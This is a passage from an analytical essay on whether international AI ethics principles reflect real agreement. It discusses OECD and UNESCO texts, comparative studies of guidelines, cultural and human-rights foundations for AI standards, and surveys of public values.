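Stricter wording is not always easier to apply. UNESCO's first value is that AI should not harm any human being or community, including economically, socially or culturally. Read literally, this would make the translation tool harmful, along with almost every other labour-saving invention, so an official has to decide which harms count, much as with the OECD's "undue". The UNESCO text also calls for "final human determination" where an AI-assisted decision may be a matter of life and death. The chatbot easily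 meets this requirement if the woman with the headache counts as the human who decides, but if that human has to be a clinician, it fails in places where clinicians are scarce.

UNESCO left some questions open on purpose in its recommendation on AI ethics. It says AI should improve people's quality of life, but it lets individuals and groups define this for themselves as long as their definition does not violate anyone's rights or dignity. When values or principles conflict, it calls for a "contextual assessment" that respects proportionality and human rights.

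### What researchers found when they compared the documents

Jessica Fjeld, who led one comparison of AI principles at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, recalls hearing about a new set almost every other day in early 2018. In *Jessica Fjeld on a New Berkman Klein Study of AI Ethical Principles* (2020), she says the vocabulary kept recurring, "but how similar was it really?" Several teams have tried to answer that by collecting documents, labelling each passage by subject and counting the labels. The largest comparison is *Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023). *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026) is more recent and covers only texts from international and European Union bodies.

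| Study | Sample | Coding | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobin and colleagues | 84 documents in five languages, to April 2019 | One researcher labelled passages; two grouped the labels | 11 principles: transparency in 73 documents, justice and fairness in 68, non-maleficence and responsibility in 60 each, privacy in 47 |
| Fjeld and colleagues | 36 documents | Grouped principles into themes | 8 themes: fairness in 100% of documents, privacy and accountability in 97% each, transparency in 94% |
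| Corrêa and colleagues | 200 documents from 37 countries in five languages | Team members each coded a share; one person reviewed everything | 17 principles |
| Golpayegani and colleagues | 13 documents, 2018–2025 | A legal researcher hand-coded six; software extracted topics from all 13 | 157 concepts, from which the team derived 10 themes |

None of the 11 principles that Jobin and colleagues identified appeared in all 84 documents. Non-maleficence (not doing harm) was more common than beneficence (doing good), which appeared in 41. Freedom and autonomy appeared in 34, trust in 28, sustainability in 14, dignity in 13 and solidarity in six.

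The number of principles a study finds depends partly on how its researchers sort the labels. Jobin's team counted calls for safety as non-maleficence and kept beneficence separate. Corrêa and colleagues merged beneficence with non-maleficence and grouped safety with reliability and trustworthiness. A document that asked only for safe systems would therefore count towards a different principle in each study. The rankings also vary with the sample. Transparency came first among Jobin's 84 documents but fourth among Fjeld's 36. Telling a drafting committee that the world has agreed on exactly five, eight or 17 principles would be unwise.

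Authorship is heavily skewed towards rich countries. The United States and the United Kingdom produced 40% of the documents in Jobin's study and 41% of those in Corrêa's larger one. Corrêa's team, which worked mainly from a university in Brazil, found seven documents from Latin America, one from India and one from the whole of Africa. Companies produced 24% of Corrêa's sample, the same share as governments. EU bodies issued eight of the 13 documents that Golpayegani's team compared.

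Some of the skew comes from the search. Corrêa's team could read only English, Portuguese, French, German and Spanish, and looked for guidelines and recommendations, though countries also express their views elsewhere, including in laws. The team notes that 17 of the African Union's 55 members had data protection and privacy laws, most of which a search for AI guidelines would miss. So the studies show who publishes AI principles in certain languages, but are little evidence of what people in the missing countries believe.

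Priorities have also shifted. In 2014, the documents in Corrêa's sample most often cited fairness, reliability and dignity. Transparency was not among the top ten principles that year, but by 2018 it led. The team suggests that scandals such as Cambridge Analytica's use of personal data for political advertising may have contributed. Almost two-thirds of the 200 documents date from 2017 to 2019, so the counts largely reflect what worried people before chatbots were widely used.

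### What a shared vocabulary proves

These counts are good evidence of which subjects writers think a text should cover, so a delegate who wants a clause on privacy or transparency will seldom have to argue that the subject belongs. The counts are much weaker evidence that the writers meant the same thing by these terms. Jobin and colleagues found large differences where they looked at meanings.

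Few of the documents defined what it means for AI to do good. Companies tended to mention benefits to customers, while other authors wrote of society, humanity, the planet or "all sentient creatures". One software industry association suggested that customer demand could prove that a product was beneficial, but an addictive game would also meet that standard. The harms specified were mostly discrimination, violations of privacy and bodily injury. Fewer documents mentioned psychological, emotional or economic harm. Two governments could both endorse "AI should benefit people and not harm them" and still disagree about whether a companion chatbot is beneficial if it makes a lonely user happier but more isolated.

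Privacy shows the same problem between countries. A table of principles would tick privacy for both China and India, although policy papers from the two countries treat consent differently. Corrêa and colleagues, citing Fjeld's study, report that a 2018 Chinese white paper treats AI as a way to obtain information beyond what people have consented to share. An Indian discussion paper from the same year argues that the public must become much more aware of the issue so that people can give effective consent.

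Fairness is no clearer. A fairness criterion has to specify what should be equal between groups, such as the share of loan applicants a system accepts or the share it wrongly rejects. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that none of the sources it discusses, including the OECD principles, chooses a criterion.

The documents are also not independent of one another. The G20 drew its principles from the OECD's, and both texts are among the six that Golpayegani's team coded by hand. The team charted the concepts that appeared in at least five of the six. These concepts form a useful common core, but counting the OECD and G20 texts as independent support for it would exaggerate the agreement. Committees can end up with the same wording because they copy a respected text, which is a sensible way to draft but tells us little about what each committee would have written alone.

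### Why loose wording wins signatures

Suppose the two officials who disagreed about the medical chatbot have to draft a clause together. A country with few doctors may refuse to sign if the clause requires advice as good as a competent doctor's, because that could deprive its people of the only advice they can get. A country with many doctors may refuse if the advice only has to be better than the help available locally, fearing that companies will use the clause to defend poor products. Both can sign "AI systems should not pose unreasonable risks", because it doesn't specify which standard applies.

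Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, described this kind of bargain in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995). People who disagree at one level can often agree at another and leave the rest unsettled. Constitution-makers may agree on freedom of speech while disagreeing about what it covers. Judges may agree that a particular defendant should win while holding different theories of justice. Sunstein sees merit in such agreements because they let people with deep disagreements live and work together without giving up their fundamental beliefs. UNESCO's "quality of life" clause is an unusually open example, because the text leaves the definition to others.

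Sunstein was mainly interested in agreement on particular cases, which he thought courts usually rely on. International AI texts mostly record agreement on abstract principles and leave out particular cases. This makes them easier to sign but less useful to someone who has to judge an AI system's behaviour, because the disagreement returns with the first hard case.

In *Rules versus Standards* (1992), another American legal scholar, Louis Kaplow, compared the costs of two ways of wording a law. A rule settles the content of the law in advance, as with a ban on driving faster than 55 miles per hour. What Kaplow calls a "standard", such as a ban on driving at an excessive speed, leaves a judge to decide the content afterwards. (This is nearly the opposite of a technical standard.) Rules cost more to write, because drafters have to gather the information and settle the arguments first. Once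 the law is in force, standards cost more, because everyone who wants to comply has to predict what a judge will decide, and the judge has to work it out each time.

Kaplow argues that rules are worth the effort of drafting when the same situation arises often, and that standards suit situations that are rare or varied. Chatbots constantly receive questions about headaches, so a detailed rule on when to recommend emergency care could be well worth drafting. Nobody can yet list all the ways an AI agent might misuse access to a company's accounts, so a general ban on unreasonable risk makes sense there. But Kaplow's comparison assumes that an adjudicator will eventually decide what the standard requires. No court enforces the OECD and UNESCO principles, so their drafters put off the difficult decisions without appointing anyone to make them.

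The OECD's *Evolving with innovation* defends flexible wording on the practical grounds that countries differ in culture and economic circumstances, and that each government can adapt non-binding principles at a manageable pace. It also explains that the drafters chose terms such as "fairness" and "transparency" instead of "ethics", which they considered subjective because values vary between cultures. That reasoning is only partly convincing because, although "transparency" may be easier to define than "ethics", ideas of "fairness" vary between cultures too.

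### The case against vague texts

Critics doubt that vague principles are an honest first step. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (Carroll, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) summarises their complaints. Some writers see little beyond good intentions in the documents that set out such principles, and others, including Mittelstadt, suspect "virtue-signalling" meant to delay regulation. The documents give developers few steps to follow and leave conflicts unresolved, such as those between transparency and privacy. There is little evidence that they have changed how developers design AI, and developers report pressure to put performance and innovation first.

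Figures from Corrêa and colleagues fit this criticism. About 98% of their 200 documents contain guidelines with no legal force, and only 2% offer practical tools for applying the principles. Fewer than one in five of the government documents propose binding rules, although governments could have done so. But most of the documents date from before 2020, and we would expect the same figures if their authors were sincere and had only just begun. Motives are hard to infer from a text, and a company might publish principles both to improve its image and because its staff believe in them.

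The criticism that vague wording hides disagreement is better supported, because it doesn't depend on anyone's motives. If one government thinks "privacy" requires consent and another does not, both can sign the same sentence, but each may then expect something the other never intended to do. *Seeking Human Security Consensus* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) concludes that there is still no consensus on the value standards that generative AI should meet, despite years of declarations.

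### How later practice can fill in the words

The main reply to the critics is that a vague text can become precise later. Kaplow observed that a standard may turn into something like a rule once a court has applied it and other courts follow the decision. The European Convention on Human Rights bans "degrading" punishment without defining the word. In *Tyrer v United Kingdom* (1978), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that birching a 15-year-old boy on the Isle of Man had been degrading, which gave governments guidance on the word's meaning that the treaty had not provided.

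Something similar has begun to happen with AI through legislation. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, four of the widely shared principles (fairness, transparency, accountability and privacy) have passed into law. The OECD reports that the European Union, the Council of Europe, Japan and the United States have drawn on its definitions of an AI system and its life cycle. But this example only partly supports the defenders of vague wording. The definitions are among the most precise parts of the OECD's text, and legislators could copy them because the drafters had already worked out the wording.

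Practice also develops unevenly. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026), which covers 135 countries, found that countries in the Global South accounted for 203 of the 306 new cases in which a national framework covered one of its indicators. But 78% of such cases there are non-binding, compared with 42% in the Global North. The Index also found credible evidence that governments in 35 countries had used AI systems posing an unacceptable risk. That category may not match UNESCO's ban on social scoring and mass surveillance, but the finding suggests that adopting firm language does not reliably change what governments do. Even where national laws specify what a principle requires, each country may specify something different, which would leave the shared text as vague as before.

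Drafters could also start from cases. Researchers at Nanjing University (He and colleagues) collected 1,126 real incidents involving generative AI from news reports, incident databases and other sources. Four researchers coded the descriptions, found 31 recurring concerns and grouped them into 12 categories. The categories fall into three layers, from basic human safety, which the team treats as non-negotiable everywhere, to values that legitimately vary between societies. The team had held back a quarter of the incidents to test the scheme, and every one fitted an existing category. That shows the categories are broad enough, but it doesn't show that people elsewhere would choose the same ones, because the same team chose and sorted the incidents.

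Incidents could still help a drafting committee reach the kind of agreement that Sunstein thought courts were good at. Governments could attach to their principles a list of cases whose verdicts they all accept, and add to it each year. An obvious first entry would be the chatbot in Bean and colleagues' study that advised someone describing symptoms of a bleed around the brain to lie down in a dark room. Officials from Kenya and Norway could presumably agree that this advice was harmful without first agreeing on what "undue" means.

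## Choosing whose values set the standard

Officials from different countries may agree that advice that could kill a patient is harmful, but they would disagree about other cases. Suppose a hospital chatbot explains test results to patients, and a man asks it not to tell his elderly mother that she has cancer. One official thinks the chatbot should refuse, because the result belongs to the mother. Another, from a place where families often hear such news first and decide how much to pass on, thinks the chatbot should do as the son asks. Both can find support in the OECD and UNESCO principles, so they have to decide whose values the standard rests on.

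The main candidates for the standard are international human rights law, principles that different moral traditions can each accept, the shared morality that medical ethics relies on, human welfare, and each country's or community's own values. Governments faced a similar choice in 1947, when the United Nations began drafting the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

### How the 1948 declaration came about

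To help Eleanor Roosevelt's Commission on Human Rights as it drafted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, UNESCO surveyed philosophers, writers and political figures, including Gandhi and Aldous Huxley, about their views on human rights. UNESCO reported that the replies showed a consensus on general principles.

The French philosopher Jacques Maritain told a UNESCO conference that such a consensus was possible because people with opposed philosophies could agree "not on common speculative notions, but on common practical notions" (*The Range of Reason*, Jacques Maritain Center). He gave the example of a Christian and a rationalist who disagree about why people have rights but still draw up the same principles of action. He also described members of a UNESCO committee who said they agreed on the list of rights as long as nobody asked them why.

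The survey is weak evidence that the whole world agreed. In *Introduction for Letters to the Contrary*, the anthropologist Goodale, who searched the archives, counts 30 responses that UNESCO published in 1949 and 22 that it did not, besides many refusals. Morris Ernst, a co-founder of the American Civil Liberties Union, declined because he thought the time for general resolutions about liberty had passed. Goodale considers it implausible that the survey proved human rights to be universal, although scholars later used it to rebut critics who called those rights Western. Maritain's example is also limited, because he assumed that the Christian and the rationalist both believed in the "democratic charter". It does not show that people who reject democracy would arrive at the same principles.

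The best-known objection came from the anthropologist Melville Herskovits, who wrote the American Anthropological Association's *Statement on Human Rights* (1947). Herskovits asked how a declaration could apply to everyone without merely stating the values of Western Europe and America. He argued that people develop their personalities through their culture, so respecting individuals means respecting their cultures. He added that "no technique of qualitatively evaluating cultures has been discovered", and that the more a text grew out of one culture's beliefs, the less well it would apply to humanity as a whole. He had in mind colonial history, in which Europeans had often justified conquest, sometimes sincerely, as a civilising mission.

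The history is sound, but even if nobody can rank cultures, it does not follow that everyone should respect them all. A duty to respect them would itself be a universal standard, and some cultures reject it. Herskovits also had little to offer people whose own government mistreats them. He suggested that people might invoke their culture's underlying values to restrain the government, but this would not help a minority that the majority's culture despises.

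The American Anthropological Association later changed its position. Its members voted in 1999 for a declaration that committed them to defending human rights, according to its *2020 Statement on Anthropology and Human Rights*. The statement keeps that commitment but still describes earlier attempts to write down rights as "culture-bound".

The General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration in December 1948 by 48 votes to none, with eight countries abstaining, including the Soviet Union, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. Most of Africa was under colonial rule and had no vote. But not everyone from a colonised country shared Herskovits's worry. According to The UNESCO Courier, the Indian poet and politician Humayun Kabir wrote in his reply to the survey that the days of "closed systems of divergent civilizations" were "gone for good".

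### International human rights law

The case for using human rights law to judge AI is largely practical. Chatham House, a British policy institute, argues that human rights are specific, internationally accepted and backed by existing means of holding people to account. Assessors can look up decades of court decisions on what words such as "privacy" require. In July 2026, 180 people met in Geneva to discuss AI governance after the UN's Global Dialogue. The Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026) reports that participants wanted governments to build on human rights law and to derive red lines from it. But only 19 of the 180 represented governments, while 70 came from civil society, so the meeting is better evidence of what campaigners want than of what states would accept.

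Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, supports a role for human rights but sees two difficulties. The first is that human rights mainly govern how states treat individuals, so it is unclear what they require of a chatbot. The second is that rights against violence and interference, which have wide support, only rule things out. Rights to goods such as health care would give developers more to aim for, but fewer governments accept them in practice.

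People can also appeal to the same familiar term and reach opposite conclusions about a case. Coeckelbergh (2025) cites work by Rueda and colleagues showing that people have invoked dignity to argue both for and against robots that care for the elderly. In the cancer case, one official could say that keeping the result from the mother insults her dignity, while the other could say that having a machine announce it bluntly would insult her dignity.

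Defenders of human rights law can reply that it adapts. Gabriel draws on the philosopher Henry Shue, who held that human rights protect people against "standard threats", and these threats change over time. If AI creates new ones, people may be owed new protections. The UN's guiding principles on business and human rights already cover companies, and a project launched at the Geneva meeting is due to produce a guide for AI product teams in early 2027. Human rights law therefore seems a good source of limits that no AI system may cross. It is less useful for telling an acceptable chatbot from a beneficial one, since a system can respect everyone's rights and still do little good.

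### Agreement for different reasons

People can endorse the same principles for different moral or religious reasons, which the American philosopher John Rawls called an "overlapping consensus". Gabriel applies this idea to AI. He argues that even if someone discovered the true moral theory, they could not convince everyone of it by evidence and reasoning alone, so building it into powerful systems would impose it on people who reasonably disagree. It is fairer to look for principles that each group can accept from its own point of view.

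Different traditions may support the same standard for different reasons. Human rights may be one example, since scholars have found justifications for them in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought. Opposition to bias may be another. A liberal would object to a biased hiring system because it treats applicants unfairly. A Buddhist-based account published by the United Nations University treats such biases as part of the unsatisfactory condition that Buddhism aims to end, so an assessor from either tradition could judge the system harmful.

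Rawls distinguished this kind of consensus from a truce, which each side keeps only while the balance of power makes it worthwhile. People in an overlapping consensus have moral reasons to keep to it, so it should survive a change in their relative strength. The US and Chinese governments' statements about human control of AI may so far be closer to a truce. Coeckelbergh thinks a truce could still be a realistic start. On this view, which goes back to Thomas Hobbes, governments would accept a few minimal AI rules without needing to share any values, because unrestrained rivalry would leave all of them worse off.

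Gabriel says it may be premature to speak of an overlapping consensus on AI, because of who wrote the existing texts and how differently people interpret them. A real consensus would have to span cultures, give concrete guidance, and keep people's support once they had seen the principles in practice.

A deeper worry is that people who accept a principle for different reasons will apply it differently. Suppose one tradition respects the mother with cancer because she is an independent individual, and another because of her place in a family. Both would condemn a chatbot that hid her diagnosis to sell her vitamins, but they may disagree about the son's request. Still, a principle with several independent justifications is more durable than one with a single justification, because people who stop believing one may still accept another. The two traditions would also reach the same verdict in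 many cases, which would give officials more agreement than they have now.

People who disagree about principles might still agree on a fair way of choosing them. Rawls imagined people choosing behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own beliefs or place in society. Gabriel thinks they would probably want AI to be safe and would rule out actions that benefit nobody. More tentatively, he suggests they would want people to have opportunities to control AI and might oppose large gaps between those who gain from AI and those who lose.

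Gabriel has since developed the argument with Geoff Keeling in *A Matter of Principle?* (2025). They argue that aligning AI with human intentions, or making it "helpful, honest and harmless", gives too little guidance when several parties are involved and neglects the need to justify a system's actions to everyone affected. In the cancer case, for example, the son's intentions conflict with what his mother may want, and "harmless" doesn't settle whether telling her or staying silent would harm her. Gabriel and Keeling would have AI follow principles produced by a fair process. For the chatbot, this would mean finding a rule that people could accept without knowing whether they would be the patient or a relative.

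Critics can object that the process is not neutral, because it assumes that people are free and equal. A society where clerics or elders decide such matters might reject that premise. Gabriel's approach rests on a moral assumption, but so does every alternative, and accepting equal standing requires less agreement than accepting a complete moral theory.

In practice, nobody has yet run such a process worldwide. According to a summary by the research group MINT, Schuster and Kilov argue that the leading ways of training models on people's judgements or on written principles do not make morally controversial outputs politically legitimate.

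### The common morality of medical ethics

Doctors and ethicists have long worked without an agreed moral theory. The American philosophers Tom Beauchamp and James Childress proposed four principles for medicine: respect for autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good, and justice. They derived these from what they called the common morality, the norms that all morally serious people share, such as not killing and not lying. *Decolonial AI* (Mohamed, Png and Isaac, 2020) recounts how abuses such as the US Public Health Service's syphilis study at Tuskegee led to codes of research ethics that stressed respect for persons, beneficence and justice. Luciano Floridi and colleagues later adapted the medical principles to AI, adding that people should be able to understand and explain a system's decisions.

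This approach is attractive because it starts from duties most people already recognise, and hospitals have decades of experience applying them. But the four principles have no fixed order of priority. In the cancer case, autonomy favours telling the mother, while avoiding harm might favour not telling her. Mohamed and colleagues also note complaints that the research codes missed new kinds of harm and the experience of under-represented groups, so the "common morality" behind the principles may not be as widely shared as its name suggests.

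Beauchamp and Childress expected people to make the principles more specific for each setting. Clinicians can do so here by asking a patient in advance how much she wants to know and whom they should tell. A chatbot could ask the same questions before any results arrive. A mother could then choose to have her son hear first or to know everything herself. This helps only if the hospital asks beforehand, but it works because the two officials can accept the procedure without agreeing on how to rank autonomy against kindness.

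### Human welfare

A standard could instead judge AI by how well people's lives go. The preamble of the New Delhi declaration invokes an Indian principle that it translates as "Welfare for all, Happiness of all". Welfare is the only one of the five foundations that directly measures how much good a system does. It also fits the case of the woman with the headache, because an imperfect chatbot can count as beneficial if she is better off with it than without it.

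Gabriel points out that engineers may also find a morality based on welfare easier to build in than a theory of rights, because a reinforcement learning system learns to maximise a numerical reward, much as a utilitarian tries to maximise happiness. That is a reason to be careful, since being easy to program doesn't make a moral theory correct.

The usual objection is that a large total can hide serious losses for a few people. A poor choice of measure can make this worse. Mohamed and colleagues describe an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It relied on how much each patient's health care had cost, so it rejected Black patients more often than white ones and denied care to people who needed it. Anyone who looked only at how well the system predicted spending would have missed the problem.

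Supporters of a welfare standard can give extra weight to the worst-off, as Gabriel has urged for AI in public institutions, and can treat rights as limits on what a system may do to increase total welfare. They can also replace happiness with what the philosopher Martha Nussbaum calls capabilities, the things people are actually able to do and be, which leaves each society some freedom in how to realise them. These changes are sensible, but they borrow from the other foundations. Limiting the standard to human welfare is also a choice, and it ignores the interests of animals. Coeckelbergh notes that Nussbaum extends her approach to them.

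### Each country's own values

Supporters of local values argue that people should live under principles they have endorsed. For example, Americans who criticised algorithms used in parole decisions appealed to their own justice system's ideas of fairness and did not need a global text. Wang (2024) describes the AI guide of ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, as giving more weight to innovation and cultural sensitivity than the European Union's rules do.

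Gabriel gives three reasons why this is not enough. A practice can be oppressive and still have wide support within a society. Decent communities with different moralities come into conflict. And AI, like the internet, may be hard to divide into national versions. The first reason is the most serious, because it concerns people whom the local standard is supposed to protect. The third is partly an engineering question, and developers can already give the same model different instructions in different countries.

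Governments tested the argument in the 1990s, when leaders in Singapore, Malaysia and China defended what became known as "Asian values", saying their societies put community, order and economic development ahead of individual liberties. Bilahari Kausikan, a Singaporean ambassador, wrote that the extent of rights was "a product of the historical experiences of particular peoples". Aryeh Neier, a founder of Human Rights Watch, conceded that cultures interpret rights differently but, as Goodale recounts, dismissed Kausikan's case as a sophisticated defence of authoritarian rule.

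Many Asians disagreed with their governments about human rights. In the spring of 1993, Asian governments met in Bangkok and declared that human rights had to take account of national and regional differences. Asian activists had met there a few days earlier and declared that rights were universal and that defending them did not infringe sovereignty. Kim Dae-jung, a South Korean dissident who later became president, argued that Asia had democratic traditions of its own.

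That June, 171 states at a UN conference in Vienna agreed on a compromise. States should bear national and regional particularities in mind, but they have a duty to protect all human rights, whatever their political, economic and cultural systems. The agreement was a diplomatic success, but a government could still argue about how much weight to give those particularities.

The dispute was also narrower than it sounded. The Carnegie Council (1996) observed that no government publicly opposed all human rights, and that governments accused of arbitrary killing or slavery seldom defended these acts as part of their culture. Beyond these basic rights, cultures often agreed on what the rights were but differed over which should come first. The cancer case is an example, because both officials care about the mother's wishes and her family.

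### The charge that AI principles are Western

Mohamed and colleagues, two of whom worked at DeepMind, use the term "coloniality" for patterns of power that have outlasted colonial rule. These patterns affect who writes AI principles and which problems the writers notice. Mohamed and colleagues give the example of the Asilomar list, which they say focused on autonomous weapons and the safety of very advanced AI. They say its drafters did not recognise that risks to peace and security reach conflict zones in developing countries first, or ask whose values the list represented.

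Decolonial writers disagree about the remedy. Some want societies to stop imitating the West and build on their own traditions. Others would add neglected approaches to existing knowledge, or begin with the needs of marginalised people. A drafting committee that took the first approach might produce several regional texts, while the others could lead to one text with a broader set of authors and examples.

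Ubuntu, a family of ideas from sub-Saharan Africa, holds that "a person is a person through other persons". An assessor applying this idea would probably fault a companion chatbot that left its user more isolated, however happy she was. Confucian ethics stresses the duties that come with family roles, so a son's request on behalf of his mother would carry more weight than a stranger's, though not necessarily enough to justify deceiving her.

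Indigenous proposals often concern land and collective control. Coeckelbergh mentions Amazonian peoples who stress living in harmony with nature rather than dominating it. The CARE principles for Indigenous data, published by an international Indigenous alliance in 2019, call for communities to have authority over data about them. Under these principles, a company would do wrong by training a model on recordings of an endangered language without the community's agreement, even if each speaker had consented. A standard that recognised only individual rights could easily miss this kind of wrong.

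Adding such ideas to an existing list may not satisfy the critics. *Toward a Cultural Co-Genesis of AI Ethics* (2025) argues that people who try to be inclusive tend to tolerate cultural differences without learning anything about morality from them. People interviewed for *Lost in Translation* (2026) similarly said that widely adopted frameworks rest on particular cultural assumptions about harm and fairness.

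### What the critics' opponents say

The origin of a principle does not show whether it is right. A ban on torture is no worse for having Western drafters, but their background is a good reason to check what they left out. Human rights law also already contains some of what the critics want. *Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI*, from the Rutgers AI Ethics Lab, reports an argument by Alexander Kriebitz, Caitlin Corrigan and colleagues that cultural rights and the right to development are foundational norms within that law.

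*Cultural Differences as Excuses?* (2020), by the philosopher Pak-Hang Wong, describes two ways powerful people can use culture to excuse human rights violations. A government may say that its culture lacks a value, such as privacy, or that it holds a conflicting value, such as approval of state intervention. Wong still argues that a human rights approach to AI has to take account of cultural values, both to be philosophically complete and to work in practice.

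Western governments use the same excuse. In the birching case, the Isle of Man's representatives argued that the punishment did not outrage local opinion. The European Court of Human Rights rejected the argument, reasoning that the public might support birching precisely because it was degrading and therefore seemed a good deterrent.

Some of the supposed conflict between East and West comes from misunderstanding. China's 2017 AI plan set the goal of becoming "a primary AI innovation center of the world" by 2030. Some English translations rendered this as "the world's primary AI innovation center", and Eric Schmidt, a former chairman of Google's parent company, told an audience that China would dominate the industry. China's social credit system was a collection of separate schemes, many of them aimed at fraud and local corruption, but Western accounts often describe it as a single score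 for every citizen. Privacy is a concern in China too, where the authorities had banned more than 100 apps by 2020 for infringing users' privacy. Europe and the United States, meanwhile, had quite different privacy rules from each other.

Better translation would help negotiators find out which disagreements are real before they give up on a clause. Some disagreements would remain, because China and Western countries differ over how much power the state should have over individuals, and a privacy rule for companies does not restrict the police.

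National values are hard to defend as a standard mainly because governments do not speak for all their people. When an official says that her culture accepts surveillance, she may be describing what her ministry prefers. Cultural exceptions have often been especially harmful to women, because the people a tradition restricts seldom have the authority to define it. Even a democratic government may not speak for a minority, which can lose every vote. A claim about a society's values therefore needs evidence from its members, including those with the least power. Surveys and interviews can supply some of this evidence.

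### The words governments choose

The dispute also appears in official texts. Under the OECD principles, AI actors should respect "democratic values", and the G20's version, which China supported, contains the same phrase. *AI Impact Summit 2026* (Bhavsar, 2026) reproduces the full New Delhi declaration, which calls for shared understanding "while respecting national sovereignty". Eighty-eight countries and international organisations endorsed the declaration, which does not contain the words "human rights". It appeals to welfare and, in another Indian phrase, to the world as one family. The drafters may have left rights out to win signatures or because the summit was mainly about access and development, but the text gives a citizen nothing to cite in a complaint against her own government.

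China's rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values", and a Chinese technical standard sets a numerical test for this requirement. The twelve official values include democracy, freedom, equality and the rule of law, all terms an OECD delegate would recognise. But the same rules forbid content that incites people to overturn the socialist system, so a chatbot that explained the case for multi-party elections could be breaking the law in China even if the same answer could be seen as promoting democratic values in France.

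In the United States, President Trump signed an executive order in July 2025 that told federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The order says such models should be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not favour dogmas such as diversity, equity and inclusion. It applies only to federal purchases, so it is much narrower than the Chinese rules.

Requiring an AI system to be neutral still involves choosing values, because someone has to decide which statements are facts and which are ideology. If a model mentions past discrimination when asked about a wage gap, one official might consider the answer accurate and another might consider it partisan. The American order settles part of that question by naming diversity, equity and inclusion as a dogma. UNESCO's recommendation counts diversity among its values, so a developer could find it difficult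 to satisfy both texts with the same answer.

### A common core with local variation

Relativism and pluralism both take cultural differences seriously, but only pluralism gives a basis for judging every society by a shared standard. Relativists think that whether behaviour is right depends entirely on the culture concerned, so outsiders have no basis for criticising it. Pluralists think there are several genuine values, which reasonable societies may rank differently, but that some conduct is wrong on any reasonable ranking. If a government used AI to select members of a minority for detention and most citizens approved, a pluralist could still call this wrong, but a relativist could not. The pluralist could also accept that two countries might treat the cancer case differently.

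Coeckelbergh traces the pluralist position in information ethics to Charles Ess and Rafael Capurro, who wanted cultures to find common ground through dialogue rather than start from a fixed list. This position leads naturally to a compromise in which all countries share a core of values and interpret or add to it locally. *Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Zeng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a version with three levels, in which universal values limit those of nations and industries, which limit those of particular organisations. A hospital could then have its own policy on family involvement as long as the policy stayed within national law and the universal core.

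Deciding how large to make the core is difficult. The philosopher Michael Walzer's "minimal universal code" prohibits arbitrary killing, slavery and genocide. Almost every government accepts it, but few chatbots would break it. Adding privacy, honesty and access to health care would make the core more useful but lose some of the support. Gabriel found the same trade-off within human rights, and no choice of foundation removes it.

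European human rights law is an example of a shared standard that allows for local variation. The European Court of Human Rights gives states some freedom in how they apply a right, called the "margin of appreciation". This margin is usually wider where European countries disagree about a moral question and narrower where they have reached a consensus.

The core of an AI standard might require the hospital chatbot to follow a patient's own choice about who receives her results, and never to lie to her if she asks directly. Each country could then decide what the chatbot does when she has expressed no preference. In one country it would tell her first, in another it would refer the matter to a doctor who knows the family, and both chatbots would meet the standard. The official who sided with the son might still object to the rule against lying, but he and his colleague would then disagree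 only about that rule, and they could ask patients in both countries about it.

Governments would have an incentive to expand the part of the standard left to local values. A ministry could respond to a finding against its surveillance system by declaring the matter one of national culture. The standard could require a government that claims an exception to name the value at stake and show that the people affected share it. An independent body would have to judge the claim. The European Court of Human Rights does this for the European Convention on Human Rights, but no international body does it for AI.

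## Finding out what people value and combining the answers

The officials who disagreed about the hospital chatbot could ask patients in both countries whether it should ever withhold a diagnosis at a relative's request. They would have to decide whom to ask, how to word the question, and what to do if the answers conflicted. Researchers have already asked people around the world many questions about AI, and the results depend a good deal on the method. Even when the answers are accurate, there may be no fair way to combine them into a single ranking.

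### Choosing between accidents and between principles

The first very large attempt was the Moral Machine, an online game that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology launched in 2016. Players saw a self-driving car whose brakes had failed and chose who should die, for example an elderly passenger or a child crossing the road. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed almost 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Players generally spared people over animals, larger groups over smaller ones, and the young over the old. The preference for the young was much weaker in a cluster of countries that included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia.

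Anyone who found the website could play, and the players who described themselves were mostly young, educated men. The game also told players exactly who would die, which no real driver knows. The game's results are good evidence that moral intuitions vary between countries, but a poor measure of what each country's population thinks.

Carroll and colleagues asked about principles instead, using the 11 that Jobin and colleagues had found in AI guidelines. They ran a discrete choice experiment, in which people choose between packages of features and researchers infer how much each feature matters. Each of 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia made 11 choices between two AI systems for medicine, bank loans or teaching, and each system came with four of the principles. Because participants had to choose, they could not call every principle important, as survey respondents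 often do.

Privacy had the most influence on average, followed by fairness and transparency, while sustainability and solidarity had the least. But the effects were small. Based on the published estimates, people would choose a system offering privacy over an otherwise identical one offering solidarity only about 56% of the time.

That average combines four groups, which the team separated statistically. The 13% who cared most about privacy would choose the same system about 83% of the time. Another 8% put avoiding harm far ahead of everything else, and 32% gave some weight to every principle except solidarity. The largest group, at 47%, responded to almost nothing except responsibility, defined as developers accepting legal liability for faults and protecting whistle-blowers. Carroll's team suggests that these people trust institutions to handle the details, which would be an argument for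 regulation. However, people who clicked through carelessly to collect their payment would also seem indifferent to most principles, and the only attention check came at the start.

Chinese participants gave privacy about a third of the average weight and put fairness and transparency first. This may not reflect a national value, because they were recruited through a different platform and were especially likely to fall into the indifferent group, which lowers most of the estimates. They also gave little weight to avoiding harm. The Chinese heading for that principle, 无恶意, means roughly "without malice", although the explanation below it matched the English.

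### Answers in people's own words

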